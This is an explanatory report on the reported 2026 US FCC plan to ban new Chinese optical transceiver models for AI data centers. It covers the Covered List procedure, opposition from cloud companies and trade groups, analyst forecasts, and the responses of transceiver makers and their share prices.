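# Industry reaction to the proposed US ban on Chinese optical transceivers for AI data centers

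## What the FCC is considering and how a ban would work

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and radio equipment, has been drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, according to press reports that began in August 2026. An optical transceiver, or optical module, is a small plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light and back. AI data centers use very large numbers of them to connect their machines, and Chinese companies dominate the supply. Washington's stated concern is that Beijing could use the devices to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Cloud companies and trade groups reply that a ban would slow AI data center construction. The FCC has published no text, and most of what is known about the ban comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

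### What an optical transceiver does

Inside a server or a network switch (the box that routes data between servers), data moves as electrical pulses through metal. Copper cable can carry those pulses between machines, but at the speeds AI systems use, the signal fades within a few meters. For longer runs, operators use glass fiber, which carries data as light.

One end of an optical transceiver plugs into a port on a switch or a server's network card, and the fiber plugs into the other end. When the transceiver sends data, a signal-processing chip cleans up the electrical pulses, and a laser and modulator turn them into light. At the far end of the fiber, a photodetector in a second transceiver converts the light into current, and another chip recovers the data. DIGITIMES's *US ban on Chinese optical transceiver modules* (2026) likewise describes the modules as converters for high-speed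 fiber links inside data centers. Each module also has a small controller that runs its own firmware, and much of the security dispute concerns what that firmware could do.

AI clusters need many optical links, and each link needs two transceivers, one at each end. Thousands of processors share one training job and must constantly exchange partial results, so each processor gets its own fast network connection, and the switches above it need enough links among themselves to carry all that traffic at once. In a network with three layers of switches and no bottleneck, each processor accounts for about three links: one to the first layer, one from there to the second and one from the second to the third. If all three are optical, that makes six transceivers per processor, or 600,000 for a cluster of 100,000 processors. Real designs often need fewer, because they use copper for the shortest links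 or accept some congestion in the upper layers. The arithmetic is still consistent with Reuters' report that some data centers need millions.

Transceiver generations are named for their speed, so 800G modules carry 800 gigabits per second, and 1.6T and 3.2T modules carry 1.6 and 3.2 terabits. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经) reported in *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026) that 800G modules were already shipping to American customers in volume while the industry was moving from 1.6T to 3.2T. Suppliers had begun sending samples of the next generation for testing with Nvidia's new computing platform and with clusters of Google's AI chips. A ban on new models would therefore come while the industry was changing transceiver generations.

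### From a security determination to an import ban

The FCC can regulate data center parts because electronics emit radio-frequency energy, even when they aren't designed to transmit. Most devices that can emit this energy need an FCC equipment authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. In *Tip of the Spear*, Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) explain that this requirement covers products with digital circuitry or power supplies as well as wireless devices, which lets the agency regulate much of the technology economy. They are lawyers at Holland & Knight, a firm that advises affected companies, and they count data center equipment among the possible next targets.

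The instrument is the Covered List, which the FCC keeps under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. It names communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to US national security. The FCC cannot add to it on its own initiative, as the agency itself acknowledged in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order it adopted in July. Another body has to make a specific determination first. Egal, Guo and Weiss (2026), in *New FCC Router Rule Signals Shifting Supply Chain Approach*, set out the four possible sources:

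- an executive branch interagency body with national security expertise
- the Commerce Department, acting under a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains
- Congress, through equipment identified in the annual defense authorization act
- a national security agency such as the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security

Recent listings of whole product categories have mostly come through the interagency body, which the White House convenes. The FCC's public notice of 28 July 2026, on power inverters and robots, is an example. On 27 July the interagency body sent the FCC two determinations, each with its reasons, definitions and the wording of a list entry. The next day the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau concluded that the law required it to list the equipment, and did so without reassessing whether the threat was real. According to Goel and colleagues, the FCC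 usually acts on the next business day, and the interagency stage can also move quickly, with little formal process.

Once equipment is on the list, FCC rules bar it from receiving an authorization. The bar applies both to certification, in which an outside body reviews an application, and to the lighter procedure in which a supplier declares that its own product complies. Applicants for certification must attest that their product is not covered. Nobody can lawfully import or market a device without an authorization, and the FCC has closed the exemptions that let some equipment skip that step. Because the import ban follows from the lack of an authorization, the reports refer to "new models" and not to a halt to all shipments.

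The entries usually let a producer ask the Pentagon or, for most categories, the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which temporarily removes a product or class of products from the list. For routers, the approval lasts up to 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an applicant must disclose its ownership, including every holder of 5% or more, and submit a detailed bill of materials with the origin of each component and a dated plan to build or expand manufacturing in the United States. Recipients so far have come largely from the United States and allied countries.

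A company that wanted to fight a listing in court may have to go through several steps before a judge considers the merits, and new models would stay off the market in the meantime. Goel and colleagues note that the FCC acts through its bureau and has argued in litigation that challengers must first ask the full Commission to review the decision.

Because so much is settled before the FCC publishes anything, companies that dislike the transceiver measure have good reason to lobby early. Those that objected took their case to the White House, including National Security Council staff, without waiting for the FCC to open a docket.

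### Authorized models and installed equipment

A listing normally doesn't affect existing authorizations. Companies can keep importing and selling already authorized models, and customers can keep using what they have installed. A data center operator could keep running its Chinese 800G modules and buy more of the same model as spares. It would run into trouble at its next upgrade, because any new model or variant needs a new authorization. Morrison Foerster tells clients that the risk is in refresh cycles, not current stock.

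Much then depends on what counts as new, which the August reports did not define. Caijing identified the first versions of 1.6T modules as the borderline case, which fall between the established 800G products and the generation that most observers expect a ban to affect.

A ban could also restrict changes to models that are already authorized. Under rules from October 2025, a manufacturer cannot modify an authorized product in a way that would turn it into covered equipment, and without a waiver even a firmware update could do that. The FCC has so far granted waivers that let makers of already authorized drones and routers issue software and firmware updates until 2029, and it has allowed some hardware changes to routers where parts ran short. Transceiver makers would probably need similar waivers to patch a module or replace a discontinued chip.

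The protection for old models is not permanent either. The October 2025 rules also let the FCC stop further imports and marketing of authorized equipment, though not its use, and the agency did so on 26 June 2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington research group that has urged the FCC to adopt the broadest possible prohibitions. Its *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) says the step closes a loophole for older models and reaches everything that firms on the list produce. The FCC's action was narrower than that, because it applied only to equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, which leaves out the recent product categories. In July, however, the agency proposed the same treatment for certain drones, about seven months after foreign-made drones were added to the list.

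In this case, the FCC asked for comment in March, about three months before its June decision. Buyers of authorized Chinese transceivers therefore could not count on keeping access to those models, but they could expect some warning before losing it.

### The measure so far

US officials were interested in data center networking before the August reports. Egal and colleagues point out that the Commerce Department's technology supply chain office had a rule on data center networking equipment on its agenda in spring 2025. That autumn the FCC sought views on refusing to authorize devices that contain certain components from suspect suppliers. A summary of that notice, *FCC Proposes Rules to Block Risky Foreign Telecom Gear*, gives optical transceivers as one example.

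In June 2026 the Pentagon added Zhongji Innolight, one of the largest transceiver makers, to its 1260H list. Section 1260H of a 2021 defense act requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of companies it identifies as Chinese military companies operating directly or indirectly in the United States. This list is separate from the FCC's Covered List, and being on it does not stop the FCC from authorizing Innolight's products. The Covered List that the FCC printed on 28 July did not name Innolight.

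The FCC's July order has caused some confusion. It bars authorization of any device containing a "logic-bearing hardware component" (roughly, a part that processes data digitally) that comes from a company on the Covered List. Supporters of the rule, including David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, had cited optical transceivers as an example of such components, but the order added no transceivers or transceiver makers to the list. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) nevertheless reported in *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* that the July decision had brought transceivers under Covered List control. It then took the final rule, due in the Federal Register on 11 September, as a sign that the worst had not happened. But the component rule is separate from the reported import ban, and its publication settles nothing about the ban.

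Reuters first reported the proposed import ban on 4 August, in a story Gulf Times ran as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter said the FCC was working on a measure against new Chinese models of data center devices. Officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year, and it would take effect on publication. The sources stressed that the FCC could still change or shelve it.

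POLITICO followed within a day. Three industry officials told Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, that the administration was weighing such a ban and might place transceivers on its national security list. This supports the Reuters account that deliberations were under way, but in weaker terms, with "weighing" instead of "drafting". The officials were anxious about the scope of a ban, and because both outlets withheld names, readers can't tell whether their sources overlapped. Innolight told a caller on 5 August that it had checked and that the FCC had issued no restrictive document, according to 钛媒体's *中际旭创回应“美国光模块禁令”影响*, a brief item on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

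Some coverage overstated how far the ban had progressed. The title of Martindale (2026), *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, suggests a formal proposal. US agencies propose a rule by publishing a notice and inviting comment, and the FCC had done neither. When people call this ban "proposed", they mean that unnamed sources have described officials drafting it. It is also hard to judge how close the measure is from the lack of a published draft, because a Covered List entry can first become public on the day it takes effect.

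There was no official announcement of a ban through the autumn. On 2 September, Arnold & Porter wrote in *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) that the FCC had announced no transceiver listing and that any ban would probably go through the Covered List. In November, Reuters reported in *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026) that Microsoft and others had pressed the administration to drop the plan.

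That lobbying had raised doubts about whether the ban would go ahead. On 18 November, Reuters reported that it was moving forward, in a further story carried by AsiaOne as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter, who added that the administration could still shelve the measure if sentiment inside it changed. The FCC did not respond to Reuters, and a White House official declined to discuss the measure's progress.

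The 18 November report is the latest known news about the measure. News searches up to 6 December 2026 found no FCC action on transceivers, but a new entry would appear first on the FCC's Covered List page, so that page is the place to check the ban's current status.

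## Why cloud companies and technology trade groups oppose the ban

Technology trade groups were already in dispute with the FCC over its Covered List before anyone reported a plan for transceivers. In May 2026, eight associations wrote to the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, about the list's expansion. They included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two retail groups, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington lobbying group for technology companies. Their letter, CCIA's *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion* (2026), called for "narrow, risk-based measures" developed with industry. The more specific objection to a transceiver ban is that AI data centers cannot run without the part, and Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's supply.

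### From anonymous unease to a White House meeting

The first sign of resistance to the transceiver plan itself came from three industry officials, who told POLITICO on 4 August, the day Reuters broke the news, that they were anxious about a ban's scope. They may have meant, for instance, whether it would cover only finished modules or also the parts inside them, a point on which Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* found "significant confusion in the market". Anxiety about scope is weaker than opposition, because an official who wants a narrow ban could express it as easily as one who wants no ban. The three knew about the administration's internal deliberations and asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. POLITICO did not name their employers, so it is unclear whether they came from buyers, sellers or trade groups.

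Open opposition followed nine days later, on 13 August, when ITI wrote to the FCC asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to what Reuters calls a trade blacklist, evidently the Covered List. ITI said supply disruptions could affect data center deployment and US leadership in AI. This was a firmer position than the one it had signed in May, which called for narrow measures.

The letter is probably in the FCC's public files. The agency's log of outside contacts, FCC's *Ex Parte Presentations and Post-Reply Comment Period Filing In Permit-But-Disclosure Proceedings* (2026), lists an ITI filing that arrived on 14 August, addressed to Carr's office and to the bureau that maintains the Covered List. The log does not give the filing's subject, but the date and addressees match the letter. ITI did not ask the FCC to withhold the filing from public inspection, so the letter's full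 reasoning is probably available in docket 21-232, the equipment authorization proceeding.

On the same day, ten other trade groups asked for an extra 30 days for comments and 45 for replies on the FCC's wider proposals for that program. The FCC gave them seven days, for replies only, because "national security imperatives require expeditious action". The request concerned different rules, but the FCC's response suggests that it had little patience for industry requests to slow down.

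Some weeks after the August reports, a handful of companies met officials from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Security Council. Reuters disclosed the meeting on 11 November in a story that AsiaOne ran as *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), which named only Microsoft as a participant. A week later, a second Reuters story, also on AsiaOne, also named Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco.

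These companies do not all have the same interest. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are hyperscalers that buy huge numbers of transceivers for their own data centers. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents out AI computing power, also needs them. Cisco sells networking equipment to companies like these, so its interest is partly that of a vendor.

Only anonymous sources have described what the companies said at the meeting. Two people said the companies raised the supply chain problems that a ban would cause. Two people also said the executives told officials that complying could take up to a decade, and one said they raised the possibility that China would retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide, a laser material. Reuters' sources said the lobbying campaign as a whole, which included trade groups, argued that a ban could irreparably damage the US lead over China in AI by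 further slowing data center construction. The story does not say whether the companies made that argument at the meeting.

None of the six companies defended these arguments on the record in either story. Microsoft declined to comment, and the other five did not respond. Reuters' sources said the companies attended, but the arguments cannot be presented as any one company's public position. A White House official declined to discuss the lobbying but told Reuters that recent FCC actions against foreign equipment had brought billions of dollars of investment into US manufacturing and created thousands of jobs.

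### Trade groups that objected to the wider rules

ITI is the only trade group that Reuters names as an opponent of the transceiver ban, though its sources mention others. CCIA and INCOMPAS, an association for communications and AI infrastructure companies, both filed comments with the FCC in September, but these addressed the broader proposals the agency released in July, which cover matters such as components, importing and the revocation of existing authorizations. Neither group's announcement mentions transceivers.

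CCIA (2026) objects to rules that restrict products "just because they were made outside the United States", and asks for a more targeted approach focused on foreign adversaries. Its research center estimates that the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, rising to about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts the proposed rules. These figures come from a group that lobbies against the rules, and they don't measure the cost of a transceiver ban. A ban confined to Chinese transceivers would roughly fit CCIA's request because it would target a foreign adversary, although the group's members might still dislike the cost.

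INCOMPAS (2026) focuses mostly on the limits of the FCC's authority. It argues that the FCC should carry out the determinations of the national security bodies without widening them, and that the FCC's power over radio interference does not let it regulate the origin of every component in a device. Both arguments could matter a great deal in a dispute over the component rules, but they would be much weaker against a transceiver ban that began with a formal determination from the interagency body, because the FCC would then be following the procedure that INCOMPAS defends.

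One argument in the group's announcement also applies to the transceiver ban. Staci Pies, its senior vice president of government relations and policy, said delays in getting equipment can slow construction and make it harder for American companies to keep up in the global AI race. ITI also links late equipment to lost leadership in arguing against the transceiver ban. Pies added that broad or ambiguous rules can exclude trusted products without making anything much safer.

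### Idle chips and a slower buildout

John Miller, ITI's general counsel and executive vice president of policy, has made that case most fully in public. He told Reuters that many cloud companies have already bought the AI chips for their planned data centers, and that those chips could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. He said a ban "really threatens to arguably grind" the data center rollout to a halt.

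More chips cannot make up for missing links, so a shortage of a small part can hold up a much larger investment. In a three-layer network with no bottleneck and optical links throughout, a cluster of 100,000 processors needs 600,000 transceivers. If its owner can get only 400,000, about 67,000 processors can be fully connected and the other 33,000 sit idle. The owner has paid for all of them, and they lose value as newer chips come out.

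An operator in that position could instead use its 400,000 transceivers to link every processor to the first two layers and leave out the third. No chip would sit idle, but the cluster would split into separate blocks that could not work together on one large job. This would hurt training of very large models the most. Answering users' requests takes far fewer chips at a time, so that work could continue on the smaller blocks.

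Timing is a bigger problem for Miller's argument. Already authorized models would normally stay on sale, so companies that have already bought chips can presumably connect many of them with current modules. Those chips would be stranded only if they needed a model that had no authorization when the ban took effect, or if the older models ran short. Both are plausible while the industry is changing transceiver generations, but a ban on new models would not immediately cut off the whole Chinese supply. Two of Reuters' sources also said officials were considering a ban that would start at 3.2T modules. Morgan Stanley does not expect production of those to ramp up until 2028, when most of the chips that companies had bought by November 2026 should already be running.

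Analysts saw early on that the ban would probably take effect some time after it was announced. The market research firm TrendForce, in an analysis published on the electronics trade site I-Connect007, thought the United States might choose a transitional approach that left authorized products in use. On the day of the first report, Schuman (2026) raised the possibility of stockpiling in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*. Stockpiling would protect the companies that bought first, probably the largest ones, but worsen the shortage for everyone else.

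Outside analysts broadly support a milder version of the industry's claim. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that follows the optical equipment market, expected prices and lead times to rise and the buildout to slow, but did not predict a halt. It estimated that the ban could affect roughly half of the world's manufacturing capacity for optical modules. The earlier restrictions on Huawei are a poor guide to what this ban would cost. Cignal AI noted that US networks only ever installed about $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, whereas all the hyperscalers and many smaller cloud companies, other businesses and telecom operators use the kind of transceivers at issue.

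In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*, Jimmy Yu, a vice president at the research firm Dell'Oro Group, called this "a terrible time" to limit access to data center components, several of which are already scarce. Yu expected a disruption to raise transceiver prices sharply for the whole industry, including buyers much smaller than the hyperscalers. However, Yu mainly tracks optics used outside the data center and described the tight supply as "my understanding", so the remark carries less weight than a market estimate would.

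Counterpoint Research, which tracks transceiver sales, told the same outlet that a ban would create a significant bottleneck for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the near to medium term. It did not think the leading Western makers could replace the Chinese companies' volume within one to two years. Late deliveries would delay new clusters, and a cloud company earns nothing from a cluster until it is running. Shortages of other parts have already raised costs. Fierce Network reported that Amazon had recently raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $20 billion because of memory prices.

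To show what is at stake, Reuters cited Microsoft, which has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks data center development. A ban on new models would probably affect the planned sites more, because they will open later and use newer equipment. These figures don't show what a ban would cost Microsoft, because they don't include how many transceivers each site needs or how many of those would be Chinese, and companies do not build everything they plan.

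Cignal AI was also cautious in August because it doubted the ban would happen. The administration had explicitly exempted optical transceivers from tariffs in 2025, and the Commerce Department had shelved a set of import restrictions, including one on Chinese data center equipment, after a trade truce with Beijing that October. The tariff exemption is awkward for the administration because it suggests that officials saw a drawback to making these parts more expensive. Cignal AI's forecast looks weaker since Reuters reported in November that the measure was moving ahead.

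### The AI race argument

ITI and the companies lobbying against the ban claim that it would harm the country as well as their own business. They argue that American AI developers lead China partly because they have more computing power, and that keeping this advantage depends on building data centers quickly. A ban would slow construction, they say, while China would still have its own transceivers and could catch up.

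The analysts' forecasts support the claim that building would slow. It is less certain that China would benefit. Chinese module makers that lost American orders would have spare capacity, which might make modules cheaper for Chinese data centers. Yet Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) notes that these makers depend on signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and on lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. A ban would therefore reduce American suppliers' sales, and Chinese makers would still depend on foreign parts that Washington could try to restrict. Cheaper modules would help Chinese developers only to the extent that they had AI chips to connect.

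A delay alone would not make the damage "irreparable", the word Reuters uses in paraphrasing the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are twelve months ahead and a ban sets them back three months without affecting their Chinese rivals. Their lead would shrink to nine months, but they could rebuild it once supply recovered. The damage would last only if the delay were longer than the lead, or if being ahead sped up further progress, so that the effects of the delay compounded. There is a case for the second, because AI companies increasingly use their own models for research. But Reuters' stories do not report that the companies made this argument, and they include no estimate of the lead or of the delay a ban would cause.

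Supporters of a ban can argue that this dependence is a reason to impose one. If American AI would suffer badly without Chinese transceivers, it already depends on a rival that could withhold them. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, argued in Reuters' first report on the ban, as carried by Fiji's FBC News, that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go" as the buildout grows. Yu thought the boom made this a bad time to restrict supply, but Kaushik saw it as a reason to act before the data centers were full of Chinese parts.

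The companies partly accept the ban's premise, since their warning about indium phosphide only makes sense if Beijing is able and perhaps willing to use its control of supplies against American industry. The greater the damage they predict from losing Chinese transceivers, the more leverage they imply China already has.

Dependence alone does not justify a ban. A ban would certainly cause some disruption, while a Chinese cutoff is only possible and would deprive Chinese makers of their American customers. However, a cutoff could be far more disruptive. The ban that officials have discussed would leave authorized models on sale, and buyers have known about it for months, whereas Beijing could stop shipments of every model without notice. The dependence argument for a ban is therefore strongest if a cutoff is reasonably likely and a ban would get replacement factories built before it came.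 It is weak if a ban would mainly produce a shortage and leave the United States no better prepared. The companies' position also has a gap, because neither of Reuters' November stories mentions any plan from them to reduce the dependence without a ban.

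## What equipment vendors and transceiver makers say

Cloud companies, which buy transceivers, oppose the ban. Network hardware companies are more divided, because a ban would shift business from some of them to others. Makers of switches and routers need transceivers to go with their products, and the two that have spoken to the press fear a ban. American transceiver makers would face less competition from China, and one has told investors that the news helps it. The Chinese makers have the most to lose and have said little beyond reassuring shareholders.

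### Two network vendors and the price of American gear

In September 2026, two major networking equipment vendors discussed the ban with Fierce Network, which did not name them. The first said a ban would "effectively halt progress" on data centers under construction in the United States, because nobody there was making transceivers "at any volume". The second expected "some pain", meaning slower construction or more expensive transceivers. Fierce wrote in its opening that both vendors thought a ban could completely derail the buildout, but the second vendor's quoted words are much milder.

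The first vendor may also have been picturing a harsher measure, because Fierce described the plan as a ban on all Chinese-made transceivers, while officials have discussed banning only new models.

Neither vendor expected to profit from the removal of Chinese suppliers. A company that moved production to the United States would have to pay for the factory and train a workforce, since much of the skilled labor is in Southeast Asia. It would also need its component suppliers to follow, or ship the parts in. The first vendor said supply chains were "basically optimized around production in Malaysia or China", and both thought moving them would take years.

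They also doubted that customers would pay for the result. According to the first vendor, customers expect American-made gear to cost 5% to 7% more, while manufacturers expect a premium closer to 25%. Applied Optoelectronics (2026), a Texas transceiver maker, told investors in August that customers were discussing more than 500,000 of its 1.6T modules a month, worth $300 million to $350 million, which implies a price of roughly $650 each. At that price, the gap between the two expectations is $117 to $130 per module, or $70 million to $78 million for a cluster that needs 600,000 modules.

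A hyperscaler could afford the higher price, since 100,000 AI processors cost billions of dollars, but no buyer has a reason to pay it while a rival supplier offers an equivalent module for less. The first vendor predicted that if customers refused to pay, "people are going to find ways around that". The second said the danger to its own business was that "we're forced to onshore and our equipment gets priced out of competition."

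This fear assumes a rule that would push all production into the United States. If the ban covered only Chinese modules, vendors could still buy from a non-Chinese factory in Malaysia without paying the full premium for American-made ones. But the FCC has listed foreign-made drones as a category, so a vendor could reasonably worry that it would treat transceivers the same way.

The two vendors know the supply chain firsthand, so their account of the obstacles carries some weight. The price figures are weaker evidence because both the 5% to 7% and the 25% come from one anonymous vendor, who would benefit if buyers or the government came to accept a larger premium. No customer has confirmed the lower figure, and the vendor did not break down the costs behind the higher one. Both companies also have an interest in fast construction, because delays in building data centers postpone switch orders.

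### Why the vendors point to a broadband program

Both vendors opposed using tariffs to bring production home, because they saw tariffs as compulsion and wanted incentives. The second vendor preferred the model of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal fund that helps pay for high-speed internet in places that lack it. Companies that take the money must follow the Build America, Buy America rules, which require certain network equipment to be American-made.

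The second vendor believes this worked for two reasons. The Commerce Department asked vendors what they could feasibly make in the United States, and vendors had assurance under the program that customers would pay extra for compliant equipment. A vendor could then build a factory with some confidence that it would find buyers. Competitors for the same projects had to meet the same rules, so they could not undercut it with cheaper imports of that equipment.

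An industry analyst, also anonymous, gave Fierce the similar example of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories. The law supported the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's decision to move more manufacturing to the United States. The analyst wanted any ban to come with comprehensive incentives for companies that bring production back.

BEAD is an imperfect model for AI data centers because the government helps pay for BEAD networks, so it can attach conditions and absorb part of the extra cost. Hyperscalers mostly pay for their own data centers. Microsoft's capital spending alone was $45.2 billion in a single quarter, more than the whole of BEAD, according to *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). A ban could keep out cheaper Chinese competitors, as BEAD's rules do, but without a subsidy buyers would have to cover the extra cost themselves.

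Buyers that large can also give a manufacturer the assurance that BEAD gave broadband vendors. Guancha reports that in October an existing cloud customer of Applied Optoelectronics agreed to buy at least 10% of its 1.6T modules from the company between June 2026 and May 2029, if the company meets supply and other conditions. Such contracts help a manufacturer finance new capacity, but they do not determine who pays the higher cost of producing in Texas.

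### Applied Optoelectronics and its Texas plans

Applied Optoelectronics gave the most direct response of any American maker. On its 6 August earnings call, two days after Reuters' first report, Wolfe Research analyst George Notter asked what a ban would mean for the company. Stefan Murry, the chief financial officer, called the report somewhat speculative and said it was too early to identify specific effects. But he also said that US manufacturing was probably the company's strongest attraction for customers, and that "anything that would heighten interest in that is good for us."

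Thompson Lin, the founder and chief executive, said the discussion was "really not news at all" and had been going on for quite a while. Early feedback suggested that customers would give the company a larger share of their orders, especially for American-made modules. But Lin said its capacity was fully booked until the second quarter of 2027, and that at best it could perhaps add more from the third quarter. Demand was already 20% to 40% above what it could supply.

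These remarks support part of the opponents' case, even though they come from a company that would gain from a ban. If Washington had acted that month, the company would have had almost nothing extra to sell for about a year. Its sales of the fastest products were also small. 800G sales were $12.8 million in the second quarter, about 12% of its data center revenue, and it had not yet begun shipping its first volume order for 1.6T.

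Claims of overwhelming demand also warrant some caution, because they help a company sell shares. Applied Optoelectronics raised $538.8 million from a share offering that began in May, and told investors it expected to sell more stock to pay for its factories. It spent $565.5 million on capital investment in the second quarter, about half of it as advance payments for equipment.

The company's plans changed considerably between August and November. The table compares the figures for 800G and 1.6T modules from its August call with those Guancha reported from its 5 November update. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

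| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly capacity at the time | nearly 200,000 | nearly 330,000 |
| Monthly capacity planned for the end of 2027 | over 930,000 | over 1 million |
| Share of that from Texas | over half | nearly 30% |
| Texas output this implies | over 465,000 | about 300,000 |

The company raised its overall target but cut planned output from Texas by about a third. Most of the remaining production would come from factories in Taiwan and Ningbo, China. The company expects new lines near its Texas headquarters to start several months late because it cannot get transformers, cables and other power equipment. Guancha, citing the finance chief, attributes the shortage to competition from data centers, which need the same equipment.

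The company would gain from a rule against Chinese companies, but because of its Ningbo factory, a rule against anything made in China could cover some of its own modules. In August it praised American manufacturing in general, which is safer than endorsing an unpublished rule.

Guancha also reports that in October an American company called Starman and Taiwan's Gemtek announced a smaller project, a joint $45 million investment in making 800G and 1.6T modules in the United States. Volume production is at least six months away. The figure needs confirming, because no announcement from either company has surfaced. Even if it is right, it is less than a tenth of what Applied Optoelectronics invested in one quarter. The venture would add a supplier but not change the overall supply much.

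### Lumentum and Coherent

The two larger American companies have talked about demand far more than about the ban. On Lumentum's August earnings call, neither the executives nor the analysts raised the ban. Lumentum earned $649 million that quarter from components, including lasers, and $357 million from systems, the division that sells finished transceivers. Chief executive Michael Hurlston told investors that the company was still shipping fewer lasers than customers wanted and was "way behind" on high-power lasers (Lumentum, 2026).

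This mix gives Lumentum a less obvious stake in a ban than Applied Optoelectronics has. Chinese module makers buy Lumentum's lasers, so it could lose some customers under a ban. But data centers would still need modules, and their makers would still need lasers. A supplier that cannot fill its existing orders can also replace a lost customer fairly easily. The worst outcome for Lumentum would be a shortage that reduced the total number of modules built.

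The first vendor told Fierce that "most lasers come through China". Hurlston, however, said that new Chinese laser factories had not affected Lumentum's results, and that some of the suppliers making large claims were not yet delivering to the market. Both could be right if many lasers are made elsewhere and pass through China for assembly into modules. Where the lasers are made would matter if a ban covered components.

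Lumentum is also expanding in the United States. In March it bought a chip factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, from Qorvo, and it is converting the plant to make indium phosphide lasers. Hurlston expects the first revenue in early 2028 and close to full output by the end of that year or in 2029. On 2 November the chip company Marvell announced plans to buy Lumentum. Guancha values the deal at about $115 billion and expects it to close in the first half of 2028. Marvell also supplies Chinese module makers, so the combined company would have more Chinese business to lose.

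Coherent, which makes both lasers and finished transceivers, reported revenue of $2.05 billion for the quarter that ended in June, up 34% from a year earlier. 李丹 reports in *光通信巨头Coherent业绩与指引全面超预期* that chief executive Jim Anderson called customer demand exceptionally strong and said the company was expanding capacity. Its orders already ran into 2028, according to the headline of 东方财富网's *光通信景气爆棚！Coherent季度营收首破20亿美元* (2026). Ehsan (2026) reported in *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* that by November the company expected growth above 60% and its first $4 billion quarter by fiscal 2028, but questioned whether the spending on new capacity would pay off before the biggest orders arrived.

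Coherent and Lumentum were investing heavily while the ban was still uncertain, so their expansion doesn't prove that a ban would bring production back to the US. They may also have a reason to keep quiet, since publicly supporting a ban could put their supply of indium phosphide wafers at risk. Both have paid in advance for wafers from AXT, an American company that makes them in Beijing, and exporting the material requires a Chinese license. According to Guancha, license approvals were among Anderson's concerns on a visit to China in May.

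### What share prices can and cannot show

Shares in the American companies rose within hours. Before US markets opened on 4 August, Coherent was up 14%, Lumentum 11% and the fiber maker Corning 8%, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界). The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* cites gains of 8% to 10% for Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell that day, and notes that Lumentum and Marvell rose even though the rule would remove one of their larger buyers. Investors may have expected that buyer's orders to go to other module makers, who would need the same parts.

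The shares' later moves had little to do with the excitement. Coherent lost 12% on 5 November, the day after it published its quarterly results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coherent Sheds 12% After Q1 2027 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026). Applied Optoelectronics disclosed another share offering on 17 November. AI shares were already in a broad sell-off when Reuters reported the next day that the ban was moving forward. Optical stocks rallied on 19 November, but the next morning Applied Optoelectronics fell 7%, Lumentum 5% and Coherent 4%. That left Applied Optoelectronics down 54% over the month, according to Moadel's *Applied Optoelectronics Sinks 7% as Optics Stocks Reverse Thursday's Rally* (2026).

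The rally on 19 November cannot be attributed to the ban because so much else was moving the shares that week. Later gains have the same problem. Moadel (2026) reports in *Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics Rise 6% as STMicroelectronics Buys a Photonics Startup* that the three companies rose by 5% to 6% on 3 December as the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics bought a startup that makes light-based chips. The jump on 4 August is better evidence because it followed the news so closely, although it shows only what investors expected.

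### Innolight and Eoptolink

By contrast, the Chinese makers' shares fell on 5 August, with Zhongji Innolight down by as much as 16% and Eoptolink also down. The sell-off in Chinese optical suppliers reached $19.1 billion, according to Li (2026) in *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*. That sum is the fall in market value on fears of a ban, not lost sales.

Investors had good reason to worry. The Next Web reports that Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue, about 12 billion yuan, in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. Eoptolink gets 96% of its revenue from exports, though not all to American customers. Together they hold more than 60% of the world market for modules of 800G and above. Both had recently listed shares in Hong Kong, where Innolight raised $8 billion and Eoptolink $5 billion, so they had many new shareholders to reassure.

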